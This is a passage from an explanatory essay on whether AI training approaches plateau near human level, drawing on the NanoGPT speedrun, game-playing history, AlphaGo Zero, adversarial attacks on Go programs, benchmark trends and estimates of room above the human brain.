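METR's other main caveat is that a change may help a model with 124 million parameters but do nothing for one with 100 billion or more. Jordan agrees that some of the methods probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the scores it gives to possible next tokens.

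Two of the contest's results suggest how much of the speedup carries over to somewhat larger models. In January 2025, when the small model trained 15 times as fast as at the start, Jordan applied the same methods to a model with 350 million parameters. Its training time fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup. A few months earlier, when the speedup on the small model was between 3.4-fold and 3.8-fold, he had applied the methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the biggest version of GPT-2 on a test called HellaSwag and cost $233 to train instead of $576, a 2.5-fold reduction. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely ending of a short passage. The two measures aren't quite the same, but they suggest that most but not all of the gain remains when the model is twelve times as large. METR adds that developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5,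 have adopted Muon.

Other innovations help more at large scale than at small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute various innovations from 2012 to 2023 saved. According to Gundlach, the large majority saved about the same proportion at every scale, but a few big changes saved a larger proportion as compute grew. METR's examples are the transformer and Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between parameters and data. If an innovation's advantage grows by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, that advantage is nearly four times as large after six such increases. A contest that always trains the same small model can't reveal this growth. Gundlach finds no idea in the speedrun that clearly helps more as compute grows, and finds slightly larger gains for the smaller models.

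The distance between current practice and a limit therefore depends on the scale of the training run. A recipe could be nearly optimal for a one-minute run and very wasteful for one that takes months.

### Why estimates of yearly progress differ

Algorithmic progress is the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Gundlach's post contains or cites estimates of this rate that look similar until they are compounded.

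| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, from the speedrun | Fewer arithmetic operations, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 27-fold |
| Gundlach, with data added | The same, plus better data and better use of it | 2.2-fold | 250-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Language models in general | 2.8-fold | 1,350-fold |

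Part of the disagreement is about which period to measure over. The speedrun's contestants reduced the number of arithmetic operations about 28-fold. Gundlach spreads this reduction over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, because the starting recipe reproduces a 2019 model, and gets 1.6-fold a year. Spread over the 22 months of the contest, the same reduction is more than 6-fold a year. The lower rate describes how quickly the field accumulated good ideas, while the higher rate describes how quickly a group of enthusiasts could apply them to an old recipe.

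Data make a bigger difference. The original GPT-2 models probably trained on about 100 billion tokens. Karpathy matched GPT-2 Small's score on HellaSwag with fewer than 10 billion tokens of better-filtered text, which suggests a roughly 10-fold gain. But OpenAI repeated its text many times, so some of the gain comes from using fresh text rather than better text. The newer collection may also suit HellaSwag unusually well. Gundlach suspects that better data alone, with the amount held fixed, gave a 2-fold to 4-fold gain.

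The size of the saving also depends on what is counted. Training the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy's version cost $672 in 2024, a roughly 70-fold reduction. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 10-fold of this and using fewer operations for about 3-fold, which leaves a little over 2-fold for software that makes better use of the hardware. METR also mentions Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707-fold total speedup on fixed hardware since 2019, although Whitfill and Gundlach nearly agree on the yearly saving in operations.

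The estimates can also conflict when they cover the same years. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues predict a 2.85-fold gain at small scale from their experiments, while the speedrun's yearly rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach suggests that some of the speedrun's tricks work only for that benchmark, and that his experiments probably missed some innovations.

These rates don't measure how far away the limit is. A field that improves 1.6-fold a year could be closer to its limit than one that improves 2.8-fold, or it could be further away and have fewer people working on it. Gundlach expects the speedrun to level off eventually, as other narrow optimization contests have. His informed guess is that efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude first, especially if contestants are allowed to change the architecture more.

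### Gains without retraining

A system's score can also rise while its parameters stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published the model's scores with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that presents the task, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of the history it can see. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that treats every developer's models alike, and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it has available at each step.

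The first score, 62.7%, was 37.3 points short of perfect, and changing the harness recovered all but 0.1 of those points. So none of the shortfall was firm evidence of a limit on what the trained model could do. The model looked clearly worse than people with the first harness but matched them with the second on the same day, with no further training. Treating 62.7% as the approach's limit would have wrongly put that limit below human performance.

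The higher score belongs to the model and the harness together, so it doesn't show that the model would do as well with less help. This may not matter much for the limit of the approach, since people also solve long problems better with notes. It does matter for comparisons between models, because other models might gain from harnesses designed for them. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for such comparisons. The result also doesn't show how much a better harness would help on other tests. And because 99.9% is almost the maximum score, the test can't show whether the system is slightly or vastly better than it needs to be.

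Harnesses don't always make such a difference. In Prime Intellect's comparison from August, Kimi K3 reached 2,930 training steps with one agent program, closing 52% of the gap to the human record, and 2,974 with another, closing 46%. The runs lasted for different lengths of time, so even this small difference may not be due to the program. The contrast is probably because a harness helps most when it removes a specific obstacle, such as losing track of earlier moves. It can't supply the new ideas that the agents lacked in the speedrun. A large gain from a harness is evidence that the earlier low score was not a limit, but it doesn't imply that another gain will follow.

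### Results that would indicate a near limit

If training were close to a limit, gains would keep shrinking even as effort increased and people tried new kinds of methods. In the speedrun, gains shrank in early 2025 and then grew again when new contributors joined, so the slowdown turned out not to be evidence of a nearby limit. A stall would be stronger evidence if hundreds of people and agents had been trying different approaches throughout.

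Different methods would also end up at nearly the same score. They didn't on the optimizer track, where the agents levelled off near 2,930 steps and people went on to reach about 2,600. Kim and colleagues' experiments come closest to such agreement, since three recipes with very different efficiency seem to approach similar losses with unlimited text. But this depends on extrapolating curves far beyond the data.

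A more direct sign of a limit would be that gains in efficiency stopped raising the score. A recipe that is ten times as efficient gives a developer the equivalent of ten times the compute for the same money. If the developer used all of it for training and the score didn't move, the system would be at or very near the limit of its recipe. To show that this is a limit of the whole approach, other recipes, harnesses and tools would also have to fail to raise the score, and the remaining errors would have to come mostly from wrong answer keys or missing information.

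Together, these results would still be weaker evidence than a theorem like Shannon's. Nobody has proved how much computation is needed to reach a loss of 3.28 on web text, so nobody knows whether 6.7 seconds is close to the minimum or thousands of times above it.

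## What happened when systems reached human scores

Nobody can calculate how far AI training is from its limits, but many systems have passed human scores, and their records show whether progress slowed when they did. If something about training tied its limits to human ability, scores should have flattened near the human score across many tasks, including those with plenty of room for better performance. This is easiest to check in games, because the rules determine who wins without an answer key, and a program can keep improving long after it has passed the best player.

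### Checkers and chess

Perfect play by both sides in checkers ends in a draw. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved this in 2007 by weakly solving the game, which means they found a way for either side to guarantee at least a draw from the opening position, whatever the opponent does. The solution doesn't necessarily give the best reply to an opponent's mistake, so a program could still get better at beating weak players.

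AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the first checkers program to 1951 and beginner-level play to about 1956. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. Programs took about 38 years to go from beginner to champion level, and researchers solved the game 13 years later. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, took most of these dates from Wikipedia and considers them somewhat unreliable.

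In checkers, the best possible results against strong opponents seem to be close to those of the best human. Tinsley could draw with a very strong program, and even a perfect program can only draw against a player who makes no mistakes. But this limit comes from the game itself, so it applies to every player, however they learned.

Chess leaves more room for scores above human level. In the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should average about $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. A 200-point gap gives an expected score of about 0.76.

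AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a program rated about 800, a beginner's level, in 1957. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but a single match doesn't establish who is stronger overall. No program's rating passed the human record, Kasparov's 2851, until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558.

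Programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year in the 14 years after leaving it. The first figure is rough because it relies on a rating of 800, and nobody seems to know where that rating came from. Human and machine ratings also come from different lists and may not be strictly comparable. Still, these figures show no slowdown at human level, though one should be visible if it happened. The human record rose by only 31 points between 2006 and 2020, and AI Impacts suspects that some of this was due to players learning from the programs.

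Rybka and most earlier programs chose their moves by searching ahead with rules that programmers had written, so their record is weak evidence about what a neural network can learn. It does show how much room there was to improve on human play.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, gives similar dates for Go, in which two players place stones on a board to surround territory. The first Go program appeared in 1968, and programs played better than beginners by 1987 at the latest. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

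| Game | From beginner to best human | Recorded progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | About 38 years (1956 to 1994) | 13 years, until the game was weakly solved |
| Chess | About 49 years (1957 to 2006) | 656 rating points by 2020, with no known maximum |
| Go | At least 30 years (1987 or earlier to 2017) | At least three years |

In each game, programs spent decades inside the human range before exceeding it, because the range was wide compared with the pace of progress. An observer in 1985 might have thought chess programs had reached a limit, since they had improved for 28 years without matching the champion. However, these games can't show how often systems get stuck, because machines eventually mastered all of them.

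### The same network with and without human games

Go also provides a direct test of whether human data holds a system back, because DeepMind trained the same network architecture both ways. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started by imitating human experts. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe, started from random moves and learned only from games against itself:

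1. The network takes in the board and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search program uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. The move it settles on is usually much stronger than the network's own first choice.
3. The program plays both sides of a game this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. The optimizer adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimate comes closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the next round of searches stronger.

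After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. They then tested both networks on professional games that neither had been trained on.

| Measure | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
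|---|---|---|
| Predicted the professional's next move | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Weaker | Stronger within 24 hours of training |

The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but it predicted the winners of games less accurately and lost when the two played. This fits Silver and Sutton's later argument against imitation. The result doesn't establish where the limit of imitation lies, because the human games came from amateurs and a network trained on professional games might have played better.

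The result is also weak evidence against using human data as a starting point. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but it also learned from human games and used some hand-designed features. It beat the strongest professionals 60 games to 0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11.

| Program | Elo rating |
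|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

These ratings include the games against the European champion and Lee Sedol, which tie the scale to human players. Silver and colleagues say that without these games the ratings would be unrealistically high, because the programs play mostly against versions of themselves.

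AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero both finished more than 1,000 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, so neither stalled near human level. Master finished 327 points below Zero. Starting from human games may have made it weaker, but the two programs also differed in other ways. Search had a much larger effect. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network dropped by 2,130 points and played slightly worse than AlphaGo Fan. The same trained network could therefore play far better than any human or at roughly professional level, depending on how much computation went into each move.

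Network design also affected playing strength. When researchers trained several designs on the same self-play games, replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a newer type added over 600 Elo points. Using one network to predict both moves and winners, instead of two, added about another 600. An engineer who had tested only the older design would have greatly underestimated what the training method could do.

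AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order than people do. It discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some previously unknown variations. But it learned ladders, a capturing pattern taught to beginners in their first lessons, only much later in training.

### Superhuman programs that lose to simple tricks

An average rating can hide large gaps in a program's ability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Although the opponents didn't play Go well, they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders. Human experts learned the main trick and used it, without a computer's help, to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

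The trick is to get the program to build a closed loop of stones around some of the attacker's stones, then surround and capture the loop. The program seems to misjudge how safe such loops are and doesn't defend until it is too late. People can easily explain the danger to a novice.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could remove the weakness. They let each new attacker query the program's network without limit but not see its parameters. For the first defence, they used versions of KataGo whose developer had been adding positions from known attacks to the training games since December 2022. For the second, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds.

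| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Search by the defender, in positions per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions in training | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |

Both defences worked against attacks the program had already faced, but new attackers soon found variants. Most still used loops, with differences in size and shape that hardly matter to a human defender. The attacker in the first row found a different trick, in which the program needlessly gives away two stones, relying on a recapture that the rule against repeating a position forbids.

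More search helped the Go programs but didn't make them safe from attack. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at searching 64 positions per move. Another attacker won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that searched 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times that threshold.

In a third attempt, researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the architecture was causing the weakness. The new program played at professional level but lost to the same kind of attack. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

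Whether KataGo has passed human level depends on the measure. It plays far better than any person on average, but worse than an amateur in certain positions. The comparison is a little unfair to KataGo, because human champions may also have blind spots, but nobody can make them play millions of games against an opponent that is learning to exploit them. Still, a person who loses to the loop trick can learn to avoid it after an explanation, while KataGo's successors kept losing to slight variants after extensive training. The weakness may be a limit of this training approach, though three failed defences are not enough to show that nothing else would work.

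### Why progress slows on recognition tasks

Recognizing images and speech differs from playing games because people supply the right answers and are already good at the task. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Andrew Ng (2022), a prominent teacher of machine learning, writes that progress on such tasks is usually faster while machines are catching up with people and slower after they have passed them. The book is a practical guide that gives reasons for this but no measurements.

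While people are still better than a system, they can help developers improve it. They can label more training examples accurately and explain how they avoided a mistake the system made. If a speech recognizer writes "a pear of apples", a person can see that it ignored the context. Human performance also provides a target. If people have a 2% error rate and the system has a 10% error rate, at least eight percentage points of the system's error must be avoidable, so developers know that more work should reduce it.

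Once a system makes fewer errors than people, human labels may be worse than its output, people have trouble spotting its mistakes, and nobody knows how much of the remaining error is avoidable. The lesson *Understanding human level performance* adds that it is harder for developers to decide what to fix when a system is near human level. Suppose a system makes 0.7% errors on its training examples and 0.8% on fresh ones. If the lowest possible error is 0.5%, the larger problem is that the system hasn't fitted the training examples well enough, and a bigger network might help. If the lowest possible error is 0.7%, the only remaining problem is the extra 0.1 percentage points of error on fresh examples. Developers can use a human error rate to tell which case applies only if people do better than the system.

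These reasons concern the developers' methods, not how well the system could eventually perform. They also apply to some kinds of input more than others. Ng gives the example of a speech recognizer with an error rate of 8% on recordings where people's error rate is 10%. The system may be much better than people at transcribing noisy recordings but worse at transcribing very fast speech. Developers can still use human labels and explanations to improve it on fast speech, so its overall score could keep rising quickly for a while after passing the human average.

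People are also close to the task maximum on many recognition tasks, which would slow progress even if developers kept using the same methods. Some recordings are too noisy for anyone to transcribe. If 7% of the words in Ng's example are unrecoverable, the system can improve by only one more percentage point. In chess, people were not close to the maximum, and developers could measure improvement by playing games, without human labels. If Ng's reasons and the lack of room for improvement explain the slowdown elsewhere, one would expect no slowdown at human level in chess, and there was none.

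Developers who use a human score as a target also have to choose which humans to use. In another of Ng's examples, the error rate in diagnosing from X-rays is 15% for untrained people, 10% for junior doctors, 5% for experienced doctors, and 2% for a team of doctors who discuss each image. He recommends using the team's 2%, because the lowest possible error rate can't be higher than one somebody has achieved.

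### What wrong labels do to the curve

Errors in a test's answer key can make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and a system's true error rate halves every year. Human experts get 4% of the questions wrong, and neither they nor the system ever gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| Year | True error | Measured error | Fall in measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
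| 1 | 16% | 20.2% | |
| 2 | 8% | 12.6% | 38% |
| 3 (equal to experts) | 4% | 8.8% | 30% |
| 4 | 2% | 6.9% | 22% |
| 5 | 1% | 6.0% | 14% |

The system improves at a constant rate, but the measured errors alone would make its progress appear to fade soon after it matched the experts. This effect is strongest near human level on tasks where experts make about as many mistakes as the answer key contains.

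ImageNet has this problem, and it also shows how much the date when systems pass human level depends on the human baseline. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. AI Index (2019), a report of statistics on AI, also plots the best ImageNet scores above a human score. But by Shankar and colleagues' more careful measurement, the best network of 2020 was still within the range of trained people, five years after networks had supposedly surpassed it.

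Better labelling can raise the human score too. *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* discusses labellers who disagree about the boundary between two categories. If they agree on a cutoff, such as 1.5 millimetres, they contradict each other less, and their measured accuracy rises even though their eyesight hasn't changed. A system trained on the more consistent labels also improves. Changing the labelling instructions can therefore change whether machines have passed people.

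### Finding out whether a system is better than its answer key

A system that is more accurate than the people who wrote the answer key will lose points where they were wrong. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) worked out how to detect such a system without knowing any of the true answers, by comparing an upper bound on human accuracy with a lower bound on the system's.

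The upper bound comes from how often people agree. Suppose several people label the same examples, and two of them chosen at random agree 81% of the time. If each is independently right with probability $p$, both are right $p^2$ of the time. If they tend to be right on the same examples, which is more likely, both are right at least that often. Two people who are both right must agree, so $p^2$ can't exceed 0.81, and the average person can't be right more than 90% of the time.

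The lower bound on the system's accuracy is how often it agrees with a combined human answer, such as a majority vote. Suppose that is 92%. This measure marks the system wrong when it is right and the vote is wrong, and marks it right when it repeats the vote's mistake. If the first happens more often than the second, the system's true accuracy is at least 92%, which is at least two points above the average person's.

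The number of examples also matters, because both agreement rates are estimates. With the simpler of two procedures Xu and colleagues propose, the figures above would give about 85% confidence from 10,000 examples and 98% from 20,000, but many test sets are smaller than that.

The method indicated that several existing models were very probably better than the average annotator at two language tasks: judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This is a modest standard, since the average annotator is a paid worker and not an expert. The assumption about shared mistakes is also doubtful for systems that learned from the same kind of people who labelled the test. If a model has learned a common misconception, it will repeat the annotators' mistakes where their vote is wrong, and its agreement with the answer key will overstate its accuracy.

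### General models on puzzles and mysteries

Language models learn from human text, and people judge much of their training, so they are a better test than chess programs of whether human data and judges cause a slowdown. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the solver sees a few coloured grids and transformed versions of them, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People who took the test averaged 60%.

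AI scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 72.9% and 84.6% in February 2026, then to 92.5% in July. They could have paused near the human average of 60% for a few months, but not for longer. In the nine months to February, the share of failed puzzles fell from 97% to 15.4%, halving about every three and a half months. It then took nearly five months to halve again. If that is a slowdown, it began well above the human average, as scores approached 100%. The human average is also a fairly low standard, because some of the people who took the test must have scored higher.

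Scores on a test with a different format show a similar pattern. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) turned a detective board game into a reasoning test. The solver receives the evidence of a case in stages and answers open questions in ordinary language. The researchers used an automated grader, which they checked against human assessors.

Over nine months of 2025, AI models' scores on a set of written cases rose from the lower quarter of the human comparison group to about its top 5%. Roughly half of the improvement came gradually with successive models, and the rest was a jump associated with reasoning models. The models did not stop at the median, and they crossed most of the human range much faster than chess programs, which took 49 years. The cases ran from about 1,900 to 4,000 words, and the models did worse on the longer ones, although reasoning models had an advantage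 early in a case, when there was little evidence.

A score in the top 5% of a comparison group is still below that of the best living expert, and a ranking against people doesn't measure how far a system exceeds them. A model that narrowly beat everyone in the group would have the same rank as one that solved every case.

### Measures with no human level to pass

Some measures of general models cover a longer period but have no clear human score. One is Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when the problems came out in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI released a corrected version of Tier 4 with 43 problems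 instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The two scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large. Tier 4 can no longer show whether models are still improving, because almost all of its problems have been solved.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale, so harder tests still measure progress after models max out the easier ones. By Epoch AI's figures, the best model's score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. The rate of increase over those three periods was about 9, 12 and then 16 points a year. Nobody has put people on the same scale, so the index can't show when models passed them. But its growth would probably have slowed if models had stalled at human scores on most of its tests,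 and instead it sped up.

METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which makes little difference to a 60-fold rise. METR then estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

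No particular horizon counts as human level, because people can do tasks that take weeks. Succeeding at only half of one's assignments would also not be good enough for most jobs. The horizons show that models kept improving past every task length METR can measure well. Whether that continues for month-long tasks is unknown, and failures to learn from experience or to notice one's own mistakes would probably matter more in those tasks.

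### Research that people have to judge

Results are less impressive when no program can check the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out similarly.

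This is good evidence that those agents were below expert level at research of this kind, even though models of the same period did extremely well on difficult tests. The study covered only two cases, and the judges had their own answers to the questions in mind. But research depends on choosing what to try and noticing when a result isn't convincing, and tests with a single right answer barely measure these skills.

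The rejections fit the idea that human judges limit training, since developers have no easy and reliable way to reward good research. They fit equally well with the idea that agents are still improving and haven't yet reached the authors' level. Chess programs also lost to the best players for decades. Repeating the study with newer models, on questions they can't have seen, would help tell these explanations apart, especially if the agents' engineering kept improving while experts kept rejecting their conclusions.

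## Estimates of the room above the human brain, and what researchers expect

Records of past systems cover only tasks that people have measured. A more general argument is that a limit near human ability would be a strange coincidence on almost any task. Some researchers have also tried to estimate how far systems could surpass the human brain, and hundreds have answered a survey about what they expect from current methods.

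### The coincidence argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The human range covers only a small part of the distance between no ability at a task and the best possible performance.
2. Evolution arrived at human ability through a blind search, and it had to build brains that fit through the birth canal and run on a limited supply of food. Nothing suggests that it stopped near the best possible performance.
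3. The limit of a training approach depends on things such as its architecture and optimizer, which have nothing to do with how well people perform.

If all three are true, a limit could fall inside the human range only by chance. Suppose a scale of performance has 20 equal steps, the human range covers the middle two, and a limit is equally likely to fall on any step. The limit then has a 10% chance of falling inside the human range and a 45% chance of falling above it. If a system reaches the middle of the human range, its limit must be on one of the ten remaining steps, only one of which is in that range. The chance that the limit is inside the range is still 10%, but the chance that it is above the range rises to 90%.

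Premise 1 is hard to judge because the result depends on the choice of scale. In chess, human ratings range from 800 for a beginner to a record about 2,080 points higher, and the best program of 2020 was less than 700 points above that record. The human range is therefore wide on the rating scale. It might look narrow on a scale based on computing power, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either scale.

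Premise 2 has firmer support, at least in some games. Programs have shown that human champions played far below the best possible level in chess and Go, though not in checkers.

### How limits could still depend on people

Premise 3 is weakest for language models, which depend on human text, human judges and human tests. Training on human text doesn't necessarily limit a model to the level of the people who wrote it, but human judges might limit it on tasks where they can't recognize better work. The coincidence argument is therefore much stronger for games and checkable mathematics, where rules or programs determine the reward, than for medical advice or research plans.

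Human knowledge might also set a limit. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a computational neuroscientist, predicts that AI will start to plateau at about our level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", because by then it will have absorbed nearly everything people have written and will need new facts to progress further. Those facts come from experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. In fields such as drug discovery, experiments have also become steadily less productive. Like Sutton, the author doubts that simulations can replace them. The post concludes that AI's upper limit is probably equivalent to a very intelligent person who can hold all of human knowledge in their head.

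Even this limit would be above the human range in most fields, since nobody has read more than a tiny part of what people have written. The post makes a stronger case for slow progress beyond that point than for a fixed limit there. One commenter pointed out that people learn from far less data than language models need, so better learning algorithms must be possible. The author replied that evolution may have given the brain much of its training in advance, which would make a child's learning less impressive than it seems. The commenter also expected progress to level off eventually, but far above human level.

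On some tasks, difficulty might also rise so steeply beyond human level that a far more capable system would score only slightly higher. The post gives weather forecasting as an example. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. But there is no reason for the steep part to begin exactly at human level, and computer forecasts are already far better than what people can predict by looking at the sky.

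### An estimate in orders of magnitude

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, put a number on the room above the brain, in what they call a rough research note. They measure it in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a new training method needs only a tenth of the computation for the same result, effective compute rises tenfold. Their estimate for software goes as follows:

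1. A human lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. This assumes that the brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second for 30 years.
2. A future model, which they call GPT-6, takes $10^{29}$ operations to train. They get this figure by assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 will be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, its training is $10^5$ times less efficient than human learning. That leaves at least 5 orders of magnitude of possible improvement.
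4. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.
5. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

Their GPT-6 was hypothetical, and its assumed training compute says nothing about the GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released in 2026.

The 5 orders of magnitude in step 3 depend entirely on which training run is compared with the brain. A run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations uses only 500 times as many as a human lifetime of learning, so the gap is 2.7 orders of magnitude and the total falls to between 6.7 and 14.7. Both gaps are based on the assumption that the trained model is about as capable as a person, so neither is a measurement. If a model trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations is less capable than a person, matching a person would take more compute, and the true gap is larger than 2.7.

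### Where the extra orders of magnitude come from

Later that year, Davidson and Houlden listed the possible improvements one by one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from an AI system that can fully automate AI research, which they assume takes $10^{28}$ operations to train. That is 4 orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning, but they use a range of 2 to 6 because both figures are uncertain. They then estimate how much more efficient learning could be than it is in the human brain.

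| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better material | 3 to 300-fold |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100-fold |
| The best of the variation between people, combined and extended | 3 to 10-fold |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30-fold |
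| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10-fold |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure to 10 because the same gain may appear in more than one row. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match the brain gives a total of 6 to 16.

Some rows are based on known differences between brains and computers. Signals take time to cross the brain. Each synapse, a connection between two neurons, changes according to what happens near it, whereas training software can adjust every parameter of a network using the error in its final answer. Transformers can also use one set of connection strengths in several places, which the brain can't do. Davidson and Houlden add that the human genome holds only about a billion bits, which limits how complicated an inborn learning algorithm can be. But they acknowledge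 that they are guessing when they turn these differences into numbers.

The first row has the widest range and probably the weakest basis. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses but receives only about $10^9$ data points in 30 years, counting each second as one. Chinchilla's developers recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, so by that standard the brain has far too little data for its size. If the Chinchilla law applied to brains, a much smaller network with more data could perform equally well with 1/10,000 to 1/100,000 of the computation.

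The law's published constants imply that the network would have about 250 million parameters and train on about 8 billion tokens. Language models of that size write far worse than an ordinary adult, so the law seems to describe human learning poorly. A second of experience may also teach a person much more than one token teaches a model. Davidson and Houlden warn that the brain might follow a completely different law. Without this row, the gains total 3 to 9 orders of magnitude.

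Past gains are another reason for caution. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is 2 orders of magnitude in three years, for models like GPT-2. Even their lowest total is 6 orders of magnitude.

### From efficiency to performance

All these figures describe how much less computation learning could take, or how much more a fixed amount could achieve. Predicting what a system could do with the improvement requires assuming that ability keeps growing with effective compute as it has in recent years.

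Davidson and Houlden make that assumption and add a guess about its size, using people's rank within a profession. They suppose that the median technical employee of a leading AI company ranks 1,000th in the world, 3 orders of magnitude below the best expert. They then borrow a guess that a million-fold increase in effective compute is worth 8 orders of magnitude in rank. With that increase, an AI that began at the level of the best human expert would end up ahead of that expert by nearly three times the gap between the expert and the median employee. If this is even roughly right, 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, the bottom of their range, would be enough to go far beyond the human range.

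But the present architecture may not be able to use this room, because a more efficient training method may still level off at the same score. The brain shows that some physical system can learn what a person learns with about $10^{24}$ operations, if the estimate is right, but it doesn't show that a transformer can. Davidson and Houlden don't model the possibility that the current paradigm stops improving soon after AI automates AI research, or the possibility that AI discovers a radically different paradigm.

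Their model also shows why progress can slow long before it reaches a limit. In the model, improvements get steadily harder to find as software approaches the limit. At their median settings, doubling the total research effort at first more than doubles the quality of the software, so AI-driven progress speeds up. Progress starts to slow about a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude. If that point fell near human level, observers might mistake the slowdown for the limit, even though most of the possible improvement was still ahead.

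Davidson and colleagues estimate that better chips would add 2 orders of magnitude if the current kind is improved, or 6 if chips approach the physical limits of ordinary computing. Building as many chips as solar power on Earth could run would add 5 more. With the 6 for better chips and 13 for software, the total is 24. These gains would raise performance only if the training approach can turn additional computation into better results.

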